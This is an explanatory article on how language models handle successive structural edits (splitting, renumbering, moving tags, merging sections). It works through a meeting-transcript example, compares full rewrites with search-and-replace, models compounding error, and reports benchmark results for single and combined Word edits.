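# How language models handle successive edits that change a document's structure in several places

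## What a structural edit is and how a language model carries one out

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to draft new text and to change existing documents such as minutes, manuals, contracts and reports. A *structural edit* changes a document's divisions, order, nesting, numbering or tags rather than its wording. Examples include splitting a chapter in two, moving an appendix forward and attaching a label to a different paragraph. Users often ask for several structural edits at once, look at the result, and then ask for more.

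Changing the wording of one paragraph, such as replacing "big" with "large", usually leaves the rest of the document correct. But splitting a section makes every later section number out of date, along with the contents list and any sentence that cites one of those numbers. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft system for editing long documents, treats a document as a set of units (sections, paragraphs, figures, equations), each with its own content, type, position and identifier, and records which units refer to or rely on which others. In its 1,900 test cases, the target of a local wording edit has 1.2 such links on average, compared with 8.4 for the target of a structural reorganisation. The researchers generated the documents by program and chose the density of references themselves, so these averages may not hold for other documents.

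Structural edits typically affect many places in a document, but changes to wording can too. Renaming a defined term requires changing every later use of it, and edits to content that other passages cite average 5.8 links in the same test set. Wang and colleagues point out that all such edits are awkward in prose because documents have nothing like a compiler. A broken reference will often stop a program from running, but in a report it looks fine until a reader follows it.

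An *edit location* is a place in the document that must change for the request to count as done. A *compound request* is one instruction that calls for two or more distinct changes. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of editing in Microsoft Word, sorts compound requests by whether their parts interfere with each other. If the user wants one word in bold and another paragraph indented, the order of the edits makes no difference. In 50 of the test's 96 compound cases, the order matters because an earlier edit changes what a later one applies to or where it has to go. "Split section 2 and renumber the rest" is a request of this kind, since the right numbers depend on the split.

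A *turn* is one user request and the model's response to it. The *working document* is the current version, including any errors left by earlier turns. Those errors can strongly affect later turns. In *MT-Web2Code* (2026), a test of coding agents that build and revise web pages, quality stayed similar across turns when the agents began each turn from a correct page, but fell when they began from their own previous output.

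### A transcript and three requests

One example is the transcript of a short staff meeting, which opens with a contents list and has four sections. Tags enclose each section, and the opening tag has the section's number as its id. Section 4 refers to section 3.

```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Office move
4. Questions

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
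Spending is on plan for the year.
<topic>premises</topic>
Two posts in accounts are still vacant.
</section>
<section id="3">
The new lease starts in May.
</section>
<section id="4">
A member asks about the date given in section 3.
</section>
```

Request 1: start a new section called "Hiring" at the topic tag in section 2, and renumber the rest. This takes one sentence to ask for and has seven edit locations:

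1. the new boundary inside section 2, where one section closes and another opens with id 3
2. the id of the old section 3, which becomes 4
3. the id of the old section 4, which becomes 5
4. a new contents entry, "3. Hiring"
5. the contents entry for the office move, from 3 to 4
6. the contents entry for questions, from 4 to 5
7. the cross-reference in the last section, from "section 3" to "section 4"

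The correct result:

```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Hiring
4. Office move
5. Questions

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
Spending is on plan for the year.
</section>
<section id="3">
<topic>premises</topic>
Two posts in accounts are still vacant.
</section>
<section id="4">
The new lease starts in May.
</section>
<section id="5">
A member asks about the date given in section 4.
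</section>
```

The cross-reference is probably the easiest of the seven to overlook, because the user never mentioned it and missing it leaves no visible gap. The document still has a section 3 after the split, but it is now the one about hiring, which gives no date.

The edit requires seven changes because somebody typed these numbers by hand. Word can number a list automatically, build a contents list from headings and update fields such as cross-references, so in a well-made Word file it would handle most of the seven. Park and colleagues warn about agents that type "1." and "2." as plain characters. The page looks right, but Word will not renumber those lines after the next change.

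Request 2: move the topic tag from the new section 3 to section 4. There are two edit locations, the place the tag leaves and the place it arrives. A model that changes only the second produces a *duplicated tag*, a marker that appears twice where it should appear once. A model that changes only the first loses the tag. The correct result:

```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Hiring
4. Office move
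5. Questions

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
Spending is on plan for the year.
</section>
<section id="3">
Two posts in accounts are still vacant.
</section>
<section id="4">
<topic>premises</topic>
The new lease starts in May.
</section>
<section id="5">
A member asks about the date given in section 4.
</section>
```

Request 3: merge sections 4 and 5 and keep the title of section 4. The boundary between them goes, and so does the last contents entry:

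```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Hiring
4. Office move

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
Spending is on plan for the year.
</section>
<section id="3">
Two posts in accounts are still vacant.
</section>
<section id="4">
<topic>premises</topic>
The new lease starts in May.
A member asks about the date given in section 4.
</section>
```

The cross-reference now sits inside the section it points to. Its number is still correct and the user asked for no change of wording, so the sentence should stay as it is, although a careful human editor might write "the date given above". If Request 1 had produced a *dropped split*, where the user asks for a division and the model never makes it, there would be no section 5 to merge and the whole request would be unworkable.

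### Rewriting the document or replacing passages in it

Once a model has worked out what to change, it can make the change in two main ways. In a *full rewrite*, it writes out the whole document with the changes in place. In *search-and-replace*, it quotes an old passage exactly and supplies a new one, and ordinary software makes the swap.

The rewrite is simple and can express any edit, but it requires the model to reproduce all the text that should stay the same. The correct document after Request 1 has 22 lines of text and tags, 14 of which repeat the original. In the transcript of a two-hour meeting, thousands of lines would repeat the original. The model generates each of those lines token by token, and nothing in the method ensures that they match the original. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, describes the model as "free to drift" on text that the edit should have left alone. The model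 may make a sentence slightly smoother or change a figure in a section the user had no reason to reread.

With search-and-replace, the software leaves everything outside the quoted passages unchanged, so the result depends on how accurately the model quotes the text it wants to change. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for an editing tool that Claude models use, requires the quotation to match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and to match in only one place. If there is no match, or more than one, the application should return an error, and the model can try again with a longer quotation. Other software is less strict. Liu tested the rule that the coding assistant Aider uses, under which the software changes the first match it finds. A program supplied the correct edits, which ruled out model errors, but 11 of 97 cases still came out wrong, including 6 of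 the 31 prose cases. In all 11, the quoted passage occurred more than once.

Tagged documents contain a lot of repeated text, and a structural edit can add more partway through. Suppose a model carries out Request 1 from the top down and inserts the new boundary first. The opening tag with id 3 now occurs twice, once for hiring and once for the office move. When the model next tries to change id 3 to id 4, Anthropic's rule produces an error. The first-match rule has a worse result, because the hiring section becomes 4 and the office move stays at 3. Working from the bottom up avoids the collision because the model frees each number before assigning it to another section.

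The other risk is omission. A model that rewrites the whole document has to go through every line. With search-and-replace, any passage the model doesn't quote stays unchanged, and the software can't detect that it should have changed. If the model doesn't update the cross-reference in Request 1, the software still confirms six successful replacements while the cross-reference remains incorrect.

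Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare how many tokens the two methods take in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* Let *U* be the unchanged text, *V* the new text and *A* the old passages that the model must quote, all in tokens. A rewrite takes *U* + *V* and search-and-replace takes *A* + *V*, so search-and-replace is shorter whenever *A* is smaller than *U*. This explains why the measured savings differ so much between studies. On Liu's prose cases, which change little in each document, a rewrite averaged 695 tokens and search-and-replace 45. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) compared the two on code and found almost no saving, 352,500 tokens against 357,100 in one set of runs, because the model had to write out so much old code to mark where each change belonged.

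Patches are similar to search-and-replace. The model writes a list of removed and added lines, and software applies it. OpenAI offers developers a patch tool called apply_patch. The standard patch format also includes line numbers, which removed the ambiguity in Liu's test but made the output longer, at 67 tokens compared with 45 on prose. The best format depends partly on the model's size. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a test on code changes, found that search-and-replace was the most effective format overall for larger models, while smaller open models struggled with every format.

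### Two settings that share the name "multi-turn"

Researchers use "multi-turn editing" for two different arrangements. In one, the user and the model hold a single conversation, and the model receives all of it. With each new request, Anthropic's example application resends the earlier messages, including the file as the model first read it and the replacement the model then made. *ChartEditBench* (2026) tests this kind of editing by having models revise charts over five successive turns.

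In the other arrangement, every request opens a new session, and only the document carries over. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran their simulations this way in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, across 52 kinds of professional document. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A new session, with no other record of the first, then receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order.

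In a conversation, "the new section 3" has a clear meaning, and if Request 1 dropped a sentence, the model can copy it back from the original. But the history also contains an outdated version in which section 3 is the office move, so the model has to avoid mixing up the two numberings. A fresh session has no outdated version, but it also has nothing for "new" to refer to, and the model can't recover a sentence lost in the first turn. A model could well do better in one setting than in the other, so results from fresh sessions are only indirect evidence about long chats, and vice versa.

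### Coverage and preservation

An edit can miss required changes or make unrequested ones, so judging it takes two measures. *Coverage* is the share of required edit locations that the model changed. *Preservation* is how far the model left everything outside the request unchanged. If a model returns the transcript untouched in response to Request 1, preservation is perfect but coverage is zero. If it makes all seven changes but also turns "Two posts in accounts are still vacant" into "Accounts has two vacancies", coverage is complete but only 13 of the 14 lines that should have stayed the same did.

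Tests by Tao and colleagues give a clear example of a model that scored well on preserving text but made hardly any edits. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model (a type that fills in masked stretches of text instead of writing from left to right) to edit sentences in 64 wiki passages. With search-and-replace, the model preserved 97.5% of the text outside the required edits but made only 6.8% of those edits. Its replacements went through in only about one passage in nine, so most of the text survived because the model hadn't changed anything. A version that first predicted where to edit and then filled in those places made 45.3% of the required edits and preserved 82.3% of the other text. These results from a small research model are little evidence about the assistants people use now.

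Neither measure shows whether the new text is correct. A model that changes "section 3" to "section 5" in the transcript has changed a required location, but the reference is still wrong. Tao and colleagues use a stricter form of coverage, which counts a required edit only if it appears in the output. For each edit, Park and colleagues check both the requested change and whether certain things stayed the same, such as the surrounding text, the number of paragraphs or the dimensions of a table. They choose these checks for each type of edit and do not compare the whole document, so they could miss damage that the checks don't cover.

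Early editing benchmarks largely left these problems untested. *EDITEVAL* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) combined datasets for seven tasks: fluency, clarity, coherence, paraphrasing, simplification, neutral tone and updating facts. Most of the inputs were sentences or short passages, the models were GPT-3, InstructGPT and others of their generation, and the scores mostly measured word overlap with reference edits. No task involved renumbering sections or started from a model's own earlier output. The benchmark did reveal the copying problem, however. On three datasets, returning the input unchanged scored higher than any model on GLEU, an overlap measure from grammar correction. Copying scored 86.0 for fluency, 62.9 for clarity and 77.2 for coherence. On SARI, which scores added, deleted and kept words separately, copying scored 32.3 on the same fluency set, while the best model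 scored 52.1.

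## The theory: why changes in several places may multiply errors

The simplest way to estimate how often a compound request succeeds is to assume that the model gets each edit location right with the same probability *p*, whatever happens at the others. By this *product rule*, it gets all *k* locations right with probability *p^k*. Request 1 in the transcript has seven edit locations, so at *p* = 0.98 the turn succeeds 87% of the time. Five turns of that size have 35 edit locations, and the model gets all of them right 49% of the time.

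| Success at one edit location | One turn (7 locations) | Five turns (35 locations) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 17% |
| 98% | 87% | 49% |
| 99% | 93% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Small improvements in *p* therefore matter a lot. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model can take ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of a flawless run falls to *s*. For a 50% chance, that is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. The paper assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but warns that real models break both assumptions.

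The formula also counts a document with one wrong number as a failure, the same as a badly damaged one. At 98%, five turns contain 0.7 errors on average, and more than nine in ten of the failed runs have only one or two errors.

In a full rewrite, the model must also copy the unchanged text correctly. Suppose 200 units of the document, such as sentences, should stay as they are, and the model copies each one correctly with probability 0.9995. All 200 are then copied correctly 90% of the time. If the turn also requires seven edits, each with a 98% chance of being correct, the whole turn succeeds 79% of the time, and five such turns in a row succeed 30% of the time. Search-and-replace avoids most of the loss from copying.

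In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that every token has the same error rate. They argue that a small share of tokens, perhaps 5–10%, accounts for most of the risk, and that the number of risky decisions may stop growing as a text gets longer. They have not fitted this model to data. Risk does seem uneven in documents, since copying "The chair opens the meeting" is easier than deciding which references need a new number. It is more doubtful that the number of risky decisions levels off in structural edits, because if twice as many sections follow a split section, about twice as many numbers have to change.

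### How edits depend on one another

Edits in different places are rarely independent. Sometimes the order matters. If a user asks to delete section 1 of the original transcript and add a summary to section 3, the summary goes with the office move if it is added before the deletion and with the questions if it is added after. One edit can also change the text that another applies to. After the split in Request 1, "shorten section 2" applies to one sentence instead of two.

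Renumbering makes many locations depend on a single fact. In Request 1, five of the seven locations (two section ids, two contents entries and the cross-reference) depend on everything after section 2 moving up by one. Suppose those five always succeed or fail together, with a 2% chance of failure, while the other two stay independent. The turn then succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 87% if all seven were independent, although each location is still right 98% of the time.

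*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that the chance of two locations both succeeding is exactly the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, which is positive when they tend to succeed together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits for any number of locations that hold without independence. The chance that all of them succeed is at most the chance of success at the weakest location and at least one minus the sum of the failure chances. If seven locations each succeed 98% of the time, all seven succeed together between 86% and 98% of the time, so the product rule's 87% is near the bottom of the range. For 35 locations, the range is 30% to 98%.

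*Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite result, that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than under the product rule. A two-step example shows that this is wrong. If each step fails 10% of the time and both fail together 6% of the time, at least one fails 14% of the time, so both succeed 86% of the time, compared with 81% under independence. The paper's formula allows at most 78%. With three or more steps, positive correlation between pairs doesn't guarantee a higher success rate than independence. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) constructs a case in which every pair is positively correlated but runs fail 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% under independence.

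However, correlated errors make checking less reliable. In another example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, two components each fail 5% of the time. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%. A user who asks a model to check its own edits needs the chance of both failing to be low, because an error gets through only when the edit and the check both fail.

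Tests of instruction following show that failures can share a cause. In *ComplexIF* (2026), all 14 models did better than the product rule predicts, by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three, apparently because some tasks make all their constraints harder to meet. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes the wrong number of sentences and so fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

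But *p* can also fall as a request grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested the product rule on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average when they multiplied success rates measured one instruction at a time. Using rates measured with the other instructions present cut the error to 2 points. So the instructions failed almost independently, but each was harder to follow when others were present. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when there were five others. All six models date from 2024, so the effect may be a different size in newer models.

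Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a smaller effect in a newer model and suggest that it occurs because models reason less about each question when given several at once. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when given ten graduate-level science questions at once. As the number of questions *k* grew, the amount of reasoning per question fell, typically in proportion to *k* to the power −0.54. At that rate, each of seven tasks would get about 35% of the reasoning it gets alone. Forcing models to stop reasoning early caused the same pattern of errors, which supports the explanation.

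Performance didn't drop on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. Changing "section 3" to "section 4" also needs little reasoning, but noticing that a cross-reference to it is out of date may need more. A shrinking reasoning budget could therefore leave the section ids correct but cause the model to miss outdated cross-references. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used separate questions and involved no editing.

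### What later turns do to an error

Over several turns, the result also depends on whether the model repairs its earlier errors. Suppose a turn leaves a correct document correct 87% of the time and repairs a damaged one 20% of the time. After five turns, 66% of documents are correct, compared with 49% if errors are never repaired. The share eventually levels off at about 60%, whereas without repairs it keeps falling towards zero.

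Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for reasoning steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% for those that follow an error. The higher rate after an error adds errors to runs that already contain one, but it doesn't change the number of flawless runs, since they have no steps that follow an error.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process a ledger one record at a time and write a running count on each line, with its reasoning mode switched off. Serval then changed one count in the model's history to a number 10 too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A wrong section number in a working document could persist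 in the same way, and the user's next request could act as the reminder if it happens to mention the right number.

### Two failures traced through the transcript

Suppose the model skips the split in Request 1 and returns the transcript unchanged. Request 2 is to move the topic tag from the new section 3 to section 4. But section 3 still covers the office move and has no tag, while section 4 holds the questions. A model that looks for the tag will find it in section 2 and move it to section 4, above the member's question, when the user wanted it above the sentence about the lease.

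Request 3 is to merge sections 4 and 5, and there is no section 5. If the model stops to ask, the user will probably discover the dropped split. If it guesses that the user means the last two sections, and keeps the title of the first, the result is this:

```
Contents
1. Welcome
2. Budget
3. Office move

<section id="1">
The chair opens the meeting.
</section>
<section id="2">
Spending is on plan for the year.
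Two posts in accounts are still vacant.
</section>
<section id="3">
The new lease starts in May.
<topic>premises</topic>
A member asks about the date given in section 3.
</section>
```

This version is missing the hiring section, and its topic tag is in the wrong place. It still looks correct because the numbers run in order, the contents list matches the sections and there is exactly one topic tag.

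A partial failure could do less harm. If the model leaves out the new boundary but makes the other six changes, the contents list has an entry for a hiring section that doesn't exist, and the section ids run 1, 2, 4, 5. Requests 2 and 3 then reach the right passages, because the office move is already section 4.

Now suppose Request 1 succeeds, but in Request 2 the model copies the topic tag to section 4 without removing it from section 3. Request 3 still works, since the extra tag is outside the sections it merges. The duplicate causes a problem when the user next mentions the tag, for example by asking to rename the topic from "premises" to "office". Under the rule in Anthropic's editing tool, a search for the old tag returns an error because it matches twice, and the model may then notice the duplicate. Under the first-match rule that Liu tested, the software renames the copy in the hiring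 section and leaves the other alone. The passage about vacancies is then tagged "office" and the passage about the lease is tagged "premises", so a search for repeated tags would no longer find anything.

### Possible causes inside the model

Exact copying is the most obvious weak point of a full rewrite. Training rewards a low average error per token, but as *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, this does not guarantee that a long copy will be free of errors. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code word for word. The models sometimes made errors within the passage and sometimes continued past its end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three larger models they tested, got 56% of the contract cases exactly right.

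That figure reflects more than copying, since the contract task also involves choosing the right clauses and putting them into a structured format. Further training on such tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score on contracts from 16% to 96%, so training can reduce the weakness.

Repetition seems to make copying harder. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols. All three made more mistakes with longer strings and with more exact repeats. Wen and colleagues conjecture that models copy partly by finding an earlier stretch that resembles what they have just written and continuing from there, which can lead them to the wrong place when several stretches look alike. The researchers saw signs of this inside a small model they trained to copy, but for the large models they infer it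 from the errors.

Tagged documents contain repeats of this kind. In the transcript, every section ends with the same closing tag, and nearly the same opening tag follows. But the sentences in between differ, so a model should find these repeats much easier to tell apart than repeats in a string of zeros and ones. These results therefore probably overstate the problem for ordinary documents.

A model may also fail to find every place that needs changing. Tests that ask for one item from a long text can't show how often this happens. A model that finds each of seven references 98% of the time could find all seven anywhere from 86% to 98% of the time. This range comes from the same limits as before, which *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) applies to recall. The example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that models do miss places, although the unmentioned cross-reference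 in Request 1 is one they might plausibly miss.

Another possible cause is that models have trouble keeping track of things that change, such as which section is number 3. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that transformers, the design behind most language models, can be unreliable at this even when there is little to remember.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B as it read descriptions of objects moving between boxes. Simple classifiers trained on that activity could recover the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy on the objects mentioned stayed below 30% for all the boxes together. The model seemed to work out the contents of the box it needed without keeping an up-to-date record of all of them. If assistants do the same with documents,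 they have to work out the current section numbers again each time they need them. However, CodeLlama-13B is old and small, and the experiment involved no documents.

Behavioural tests suggest that this weakness shrinks in better models. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 did much worse after just two updates, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o stayed accurate, especially when they reasoned step by step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that, as the steps went on, ChatGPT more often kept an earlier error and more often changed something correct that it hadn't been told to change. In a document, the first mistake would be a dropped split that persists, and the second would be a loss of preservation.

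A model may make errors even when it has a correct record of past decisions. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open models on scheduling, seating and logic problems while a program kept a list of the constraints so far. After a repair step, 98–100% of the remaining errors were answers that violated the listed constraints even though the list was consistent. An editing model could similarly list "Hiring" as section 3 in its notes and then write out a document without that section.

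Irrelevant or outdated text may also distract a model. Serval found that Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when it saw only the records. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, it miscounted in all 20 runs, though it did the sums on individual records about as well as before. If this carries over to editing, a model in a long chat could make numbering mistakes even while it still changes single sentences well. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) reports that GPT-4o could usually repeat an earlier instruction, but as conversations grew, it did worse on several tasks that required combining instructions. Han also saw attention concentrated on the latest turn in Llama-3.2, but a few attention maps from failed cases can't establish a cause.

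The clearest evidence that a model's own mistakes distract it comes from Sinha and colleagues, who had models keep a running sum and replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater size didn't prevent this. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no such effect. Today's strongest assistants usually reason before they answer, so they may be largely free of it. However, they can still end up working from a document that earlier edits have damaged, and reasoning won't restore a missing sentence.

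### Predictions that experiments can test

If a model's success rate on several edits at once differs from the product of its success rates on each edit alone, the edits are not independent trials. A higher rate suggests shared causes, and a lower one suggests that the edits interfere with each other or compete for the model's attention. Measuring each edit's success within the combined request, as Harada and colleagues did, would show whether *p* has changed. Splitting the request over several turns might then help. In *SWE-IF* (2025), coding models followed more instructions when given them over several turns than all at once, although how well the code worked didn't show the same benefit.

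Comparing two kinds of test should show the effect of inherited damage. Each turn starts from the model's own previous output in a *chained run* and from a correct document in a *reset run*. Until the first error, both start from equally good documents, so their success rates should match until then and differ only afterwards. If a gap appears earlier, something else must be responsible, such as a longer conversation.

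If every turn carries the same risk, the share of flawless documents falls by the same proportion each time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes this pattern as a half-life, which is about five turns at an 87% success rate per turn. If the decline slows, later turns are not necessarily safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same slowing even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

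For example, suppose half the documents have a 98% chance of staying correct through each turn and the other half have a 70% chance. Overall, 84% stay correct through the first turn. Of those still correct after four turns, 92% stay correct through the fifth. The rate rises because most of the documents with the 70% chance have already failed, even though each document's own chance stays the same.

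Running each document more than once can expose such a mixture. In this example, 54% of runs survive all five turns. If all documents were equally hard, two runs of the same document would both survive 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54), but with this mixture they both survive 42% of the time. Zhao also tested whether a longer task makes the early steps harder by comparing accuracy on the same first steps in a short and a long version of a task. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A similar test for documents would compare a model's accuracy on the same split when it is requested alone and when it is the first item in a longer request.

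## Experiments that compare one edit with several in a single request

In the dataset of edit requests behind *Edit Recommendation* (2026), about half contain one requirement, a third contain two and the rest contain three or more. If each edit succeeds or fails independently, a model's success rate on a request with several edits should equal the product of its success rates on the individual edits. Testing this product rule requires results for single edits and for combinations of the same edits.

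### The same Word edits, alone and combined

Park and colleagues' test of Word editing has 546 cases that ask for one edit and 96 that ask for several. The single edits cover 231 Word commands, from bold text to tables, footnotes and charts. The combined cases use commands from the same set and contain 319 edits in total, an average of 3.3 per case, although 53 of the 96 contain only two. A combined case fails if the saved document fails any check.

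The combined cases fall into four classes, according to how the edits affect each other:

| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: the edits don't affect each other | 46 | Centre one paragraph, set the spacing of all paragraphs to zero and start the first with a drop cap |
| Prerequisite chain: a later edit needs something an earlier one creates | 25 | Insert a column chart, then add data labels to it |
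| Changed scope: an earlier edit changes what a later one applies to | 12 | Add a row and a column to a table, split the table at the new row, then even out the columns of the upper part and the rows of the lower part |
| Coupled layout: a later position depends on earlier layout settings | 13 | Make text wrap around a shape, then move the shape to the top centre of the page |

Request 1 in the transcript would belong to the changed-scope class.

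Each edit in a combined case is linked to a single-edit case for the same command. In the chart example, the two edits are linked to a case that only inserts a chart and a case that only adds data labels. If a system fails the combined request, its results on the linked cases show whether it can make each edit separately.

### Pass rates and the product rule

Park and colleagues tested eight agent systems, each a model with software that lets it run programs and edit files. The systems could use any method, such as a script or Word itself. Three people also did all 642 tasks in Word, with no time limit. They first worked without web searches, help pages or AI. They could then try again with all three, provided they made the edits themselves. Their scores are for the final version they submitted.

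The first two columns of results in the table below show the published pass rates. The third shows the result of applying the product rule to the system's single-edit rate and the number of edits in each combined case. The last shows the share of combined cases for which the system passed every linked single edit.

| System | Single edits | Combined requests | Product rule | Every edit passed alone |
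|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5% | 84.4% | 66% | 80% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 67.6% | 61.5% | 34% | 46% |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 29% | 42% |
| ZCode (GLM-5.2) | 58.2% | 39.6% | 23% | 38% |
| OpenCode (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 57.9% | 49.0% | 23% | 29% |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 54.9% | 40.6% | 21% | 44% |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3.8-27B) | 50.4% | 31.2% | 17% | 39% |
| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3) | 47.3% | 29.2% | 15% | 27% |
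| People (mean of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% | 62% | not reported |

All eight systems did worse on combined requests. Opus 5's drop was about three of the 96 cases and could easily be chance, but Qwen Code's drop of 19 points is too large to explain that way. People lost 16 points on average, even though each had done the single edits shortly before the request that combined them. One participant fell from 82.4% to 58.3%. So the difficulty isn't limited to language models. Opus 5 scored 15 points higher than people on combined requests, compared with only slightly higher on single edits.

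The drops are still much smaller than the product rule predicts. If each edit succeeds 87.5% of the time, two edits should both succeed about 77% of the time, which is already below the 84.4% that Opus 5 achieved. Many cases have more than two edits, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to 66%. Every system did better than the rule predicts, and several of the weaker ones passed about twice as many cases as predicted.

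This comparison is rough because the two sets of cases use different mixes of commands, and the combined cases may use easier ones. An average also doesn't show which commands a system can handle. Suppose a system always succeeds at half the commands and always fails at the other half. Its single-edit rate is 50%, so the product rule gives an expected rate of 25% for pairs. But if every request pairs two commands from the same half, the system passes 50% of them.

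The last column avoids both problems because it is based on the commands each request contains. On this measure, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B did worse on combined requests than their results on the separate edits would suggest. Opus 5 passed 84% of the combined cases, and it passed every linked single edit for 80% of them.

However, this measure makes combined requests look better than they should, because some runs fail before anyone can judge the edit. Three edits requested separately take three runs, any of which can fail, while a combined request takes only one. GPT-5.6 produced no document, or an unusable one, in 18% of all cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was limited to 50 steps and ten minutes per case, produced no document in 42%.

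A cleaner experiment would add edits to one request one at a time and keep everything else the same. *Complex-Edit* (2025) does this for images, with a series of requests in which each repeats the previous request's edits and adds one more. The number of edits isn't always clear, though, because some are merged. For example, "add a ball of yarn" and "make the yarn red" become "add a red ball of yarn".

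### Which combinations fail

Pass rates for the four classes don't follow the order one might expect:

| Model | Additive | Prerequisite chain | Changed scope | Coupled layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 52% | 83% | 77% |
| K3 | 48% | 48% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43% | 32% | 58% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39% | 36% | 67% | 31% |
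| Qwen3.8-27B | 30% | 24% | 67% | 15% |
| MiniMax M3 | 35% | 16% | 42% | 23% |

All eight systems did best on the changed-scope cases, which most resemble a split followed by renumbering. This is mildly encouraging, but there are only 12 such cases, and they involve tables, diagrams, equations and lists rather than numbers typed into headings and sentences. Additive cases aren't the easiest, although their edits are independent. They average more than four edits each, compared with at most 2.5 across the other three classes combined.

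The links help show whether a system failed a combined case because it can't do one of the edits at all or because it can do each edit but not the combination. Opus 5 passed every linked single edit for 77 of the combined cases, and it passed 68 of those 77. K3 passed 30 of 40 such cases, GPT-5.6 passed 29 of 44, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 24 of 42. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

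Luck can also make an edit pass in combination after it failed alone. Opus 5 passed 13 of the 19 combined cases for which it had failed at least one linked single edit. Across all systems, 11% of the edits with a verdict in both settings failed alone and passed in combination. Park and colleagues point out that another edit, or no edit, can produce the right final state. For instance, the check for ungrouping shapes passes if they were never grouped.

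Combining edits did the most harm in coupled-layout cases, where 28% of the edits that had passed alone failed in the combined request, compared with 5–9% in the other classes. Of the 48 coupled-layout edits that failed when combined, 45 had passed alone. In additive cases, 113 of the 195 failed edits had also failed alone, so most of those failures reflect commands that the systems couldn't carry out even separately. These figures cover only the two thirds of edits that were judged both alone and in the combined request, and they leave out runs that produced no document.

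The losses in coupled-layout cases come mainly from GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax M3. When several edits were combined in one request, these four systems completed only 36–69% of the edits they had completed when each was requested alone. The other four systems completed at least 90% of such edits in every class.

The effect of combining edits also depends on the type of content. Among edits that had passed alone, 99.5% of those to paragraphs also passed in combination, as did 96% of those to text formatting and 95% of those to tables. The rate was only 80% for the position and shape of drawn objects and 62% for pictures. For lists it was 83%, based on just 42 edits. Most of the harm from combining edits therefore involves shadows, rotation and alignment, which a plain tagged transcript doesn't have.

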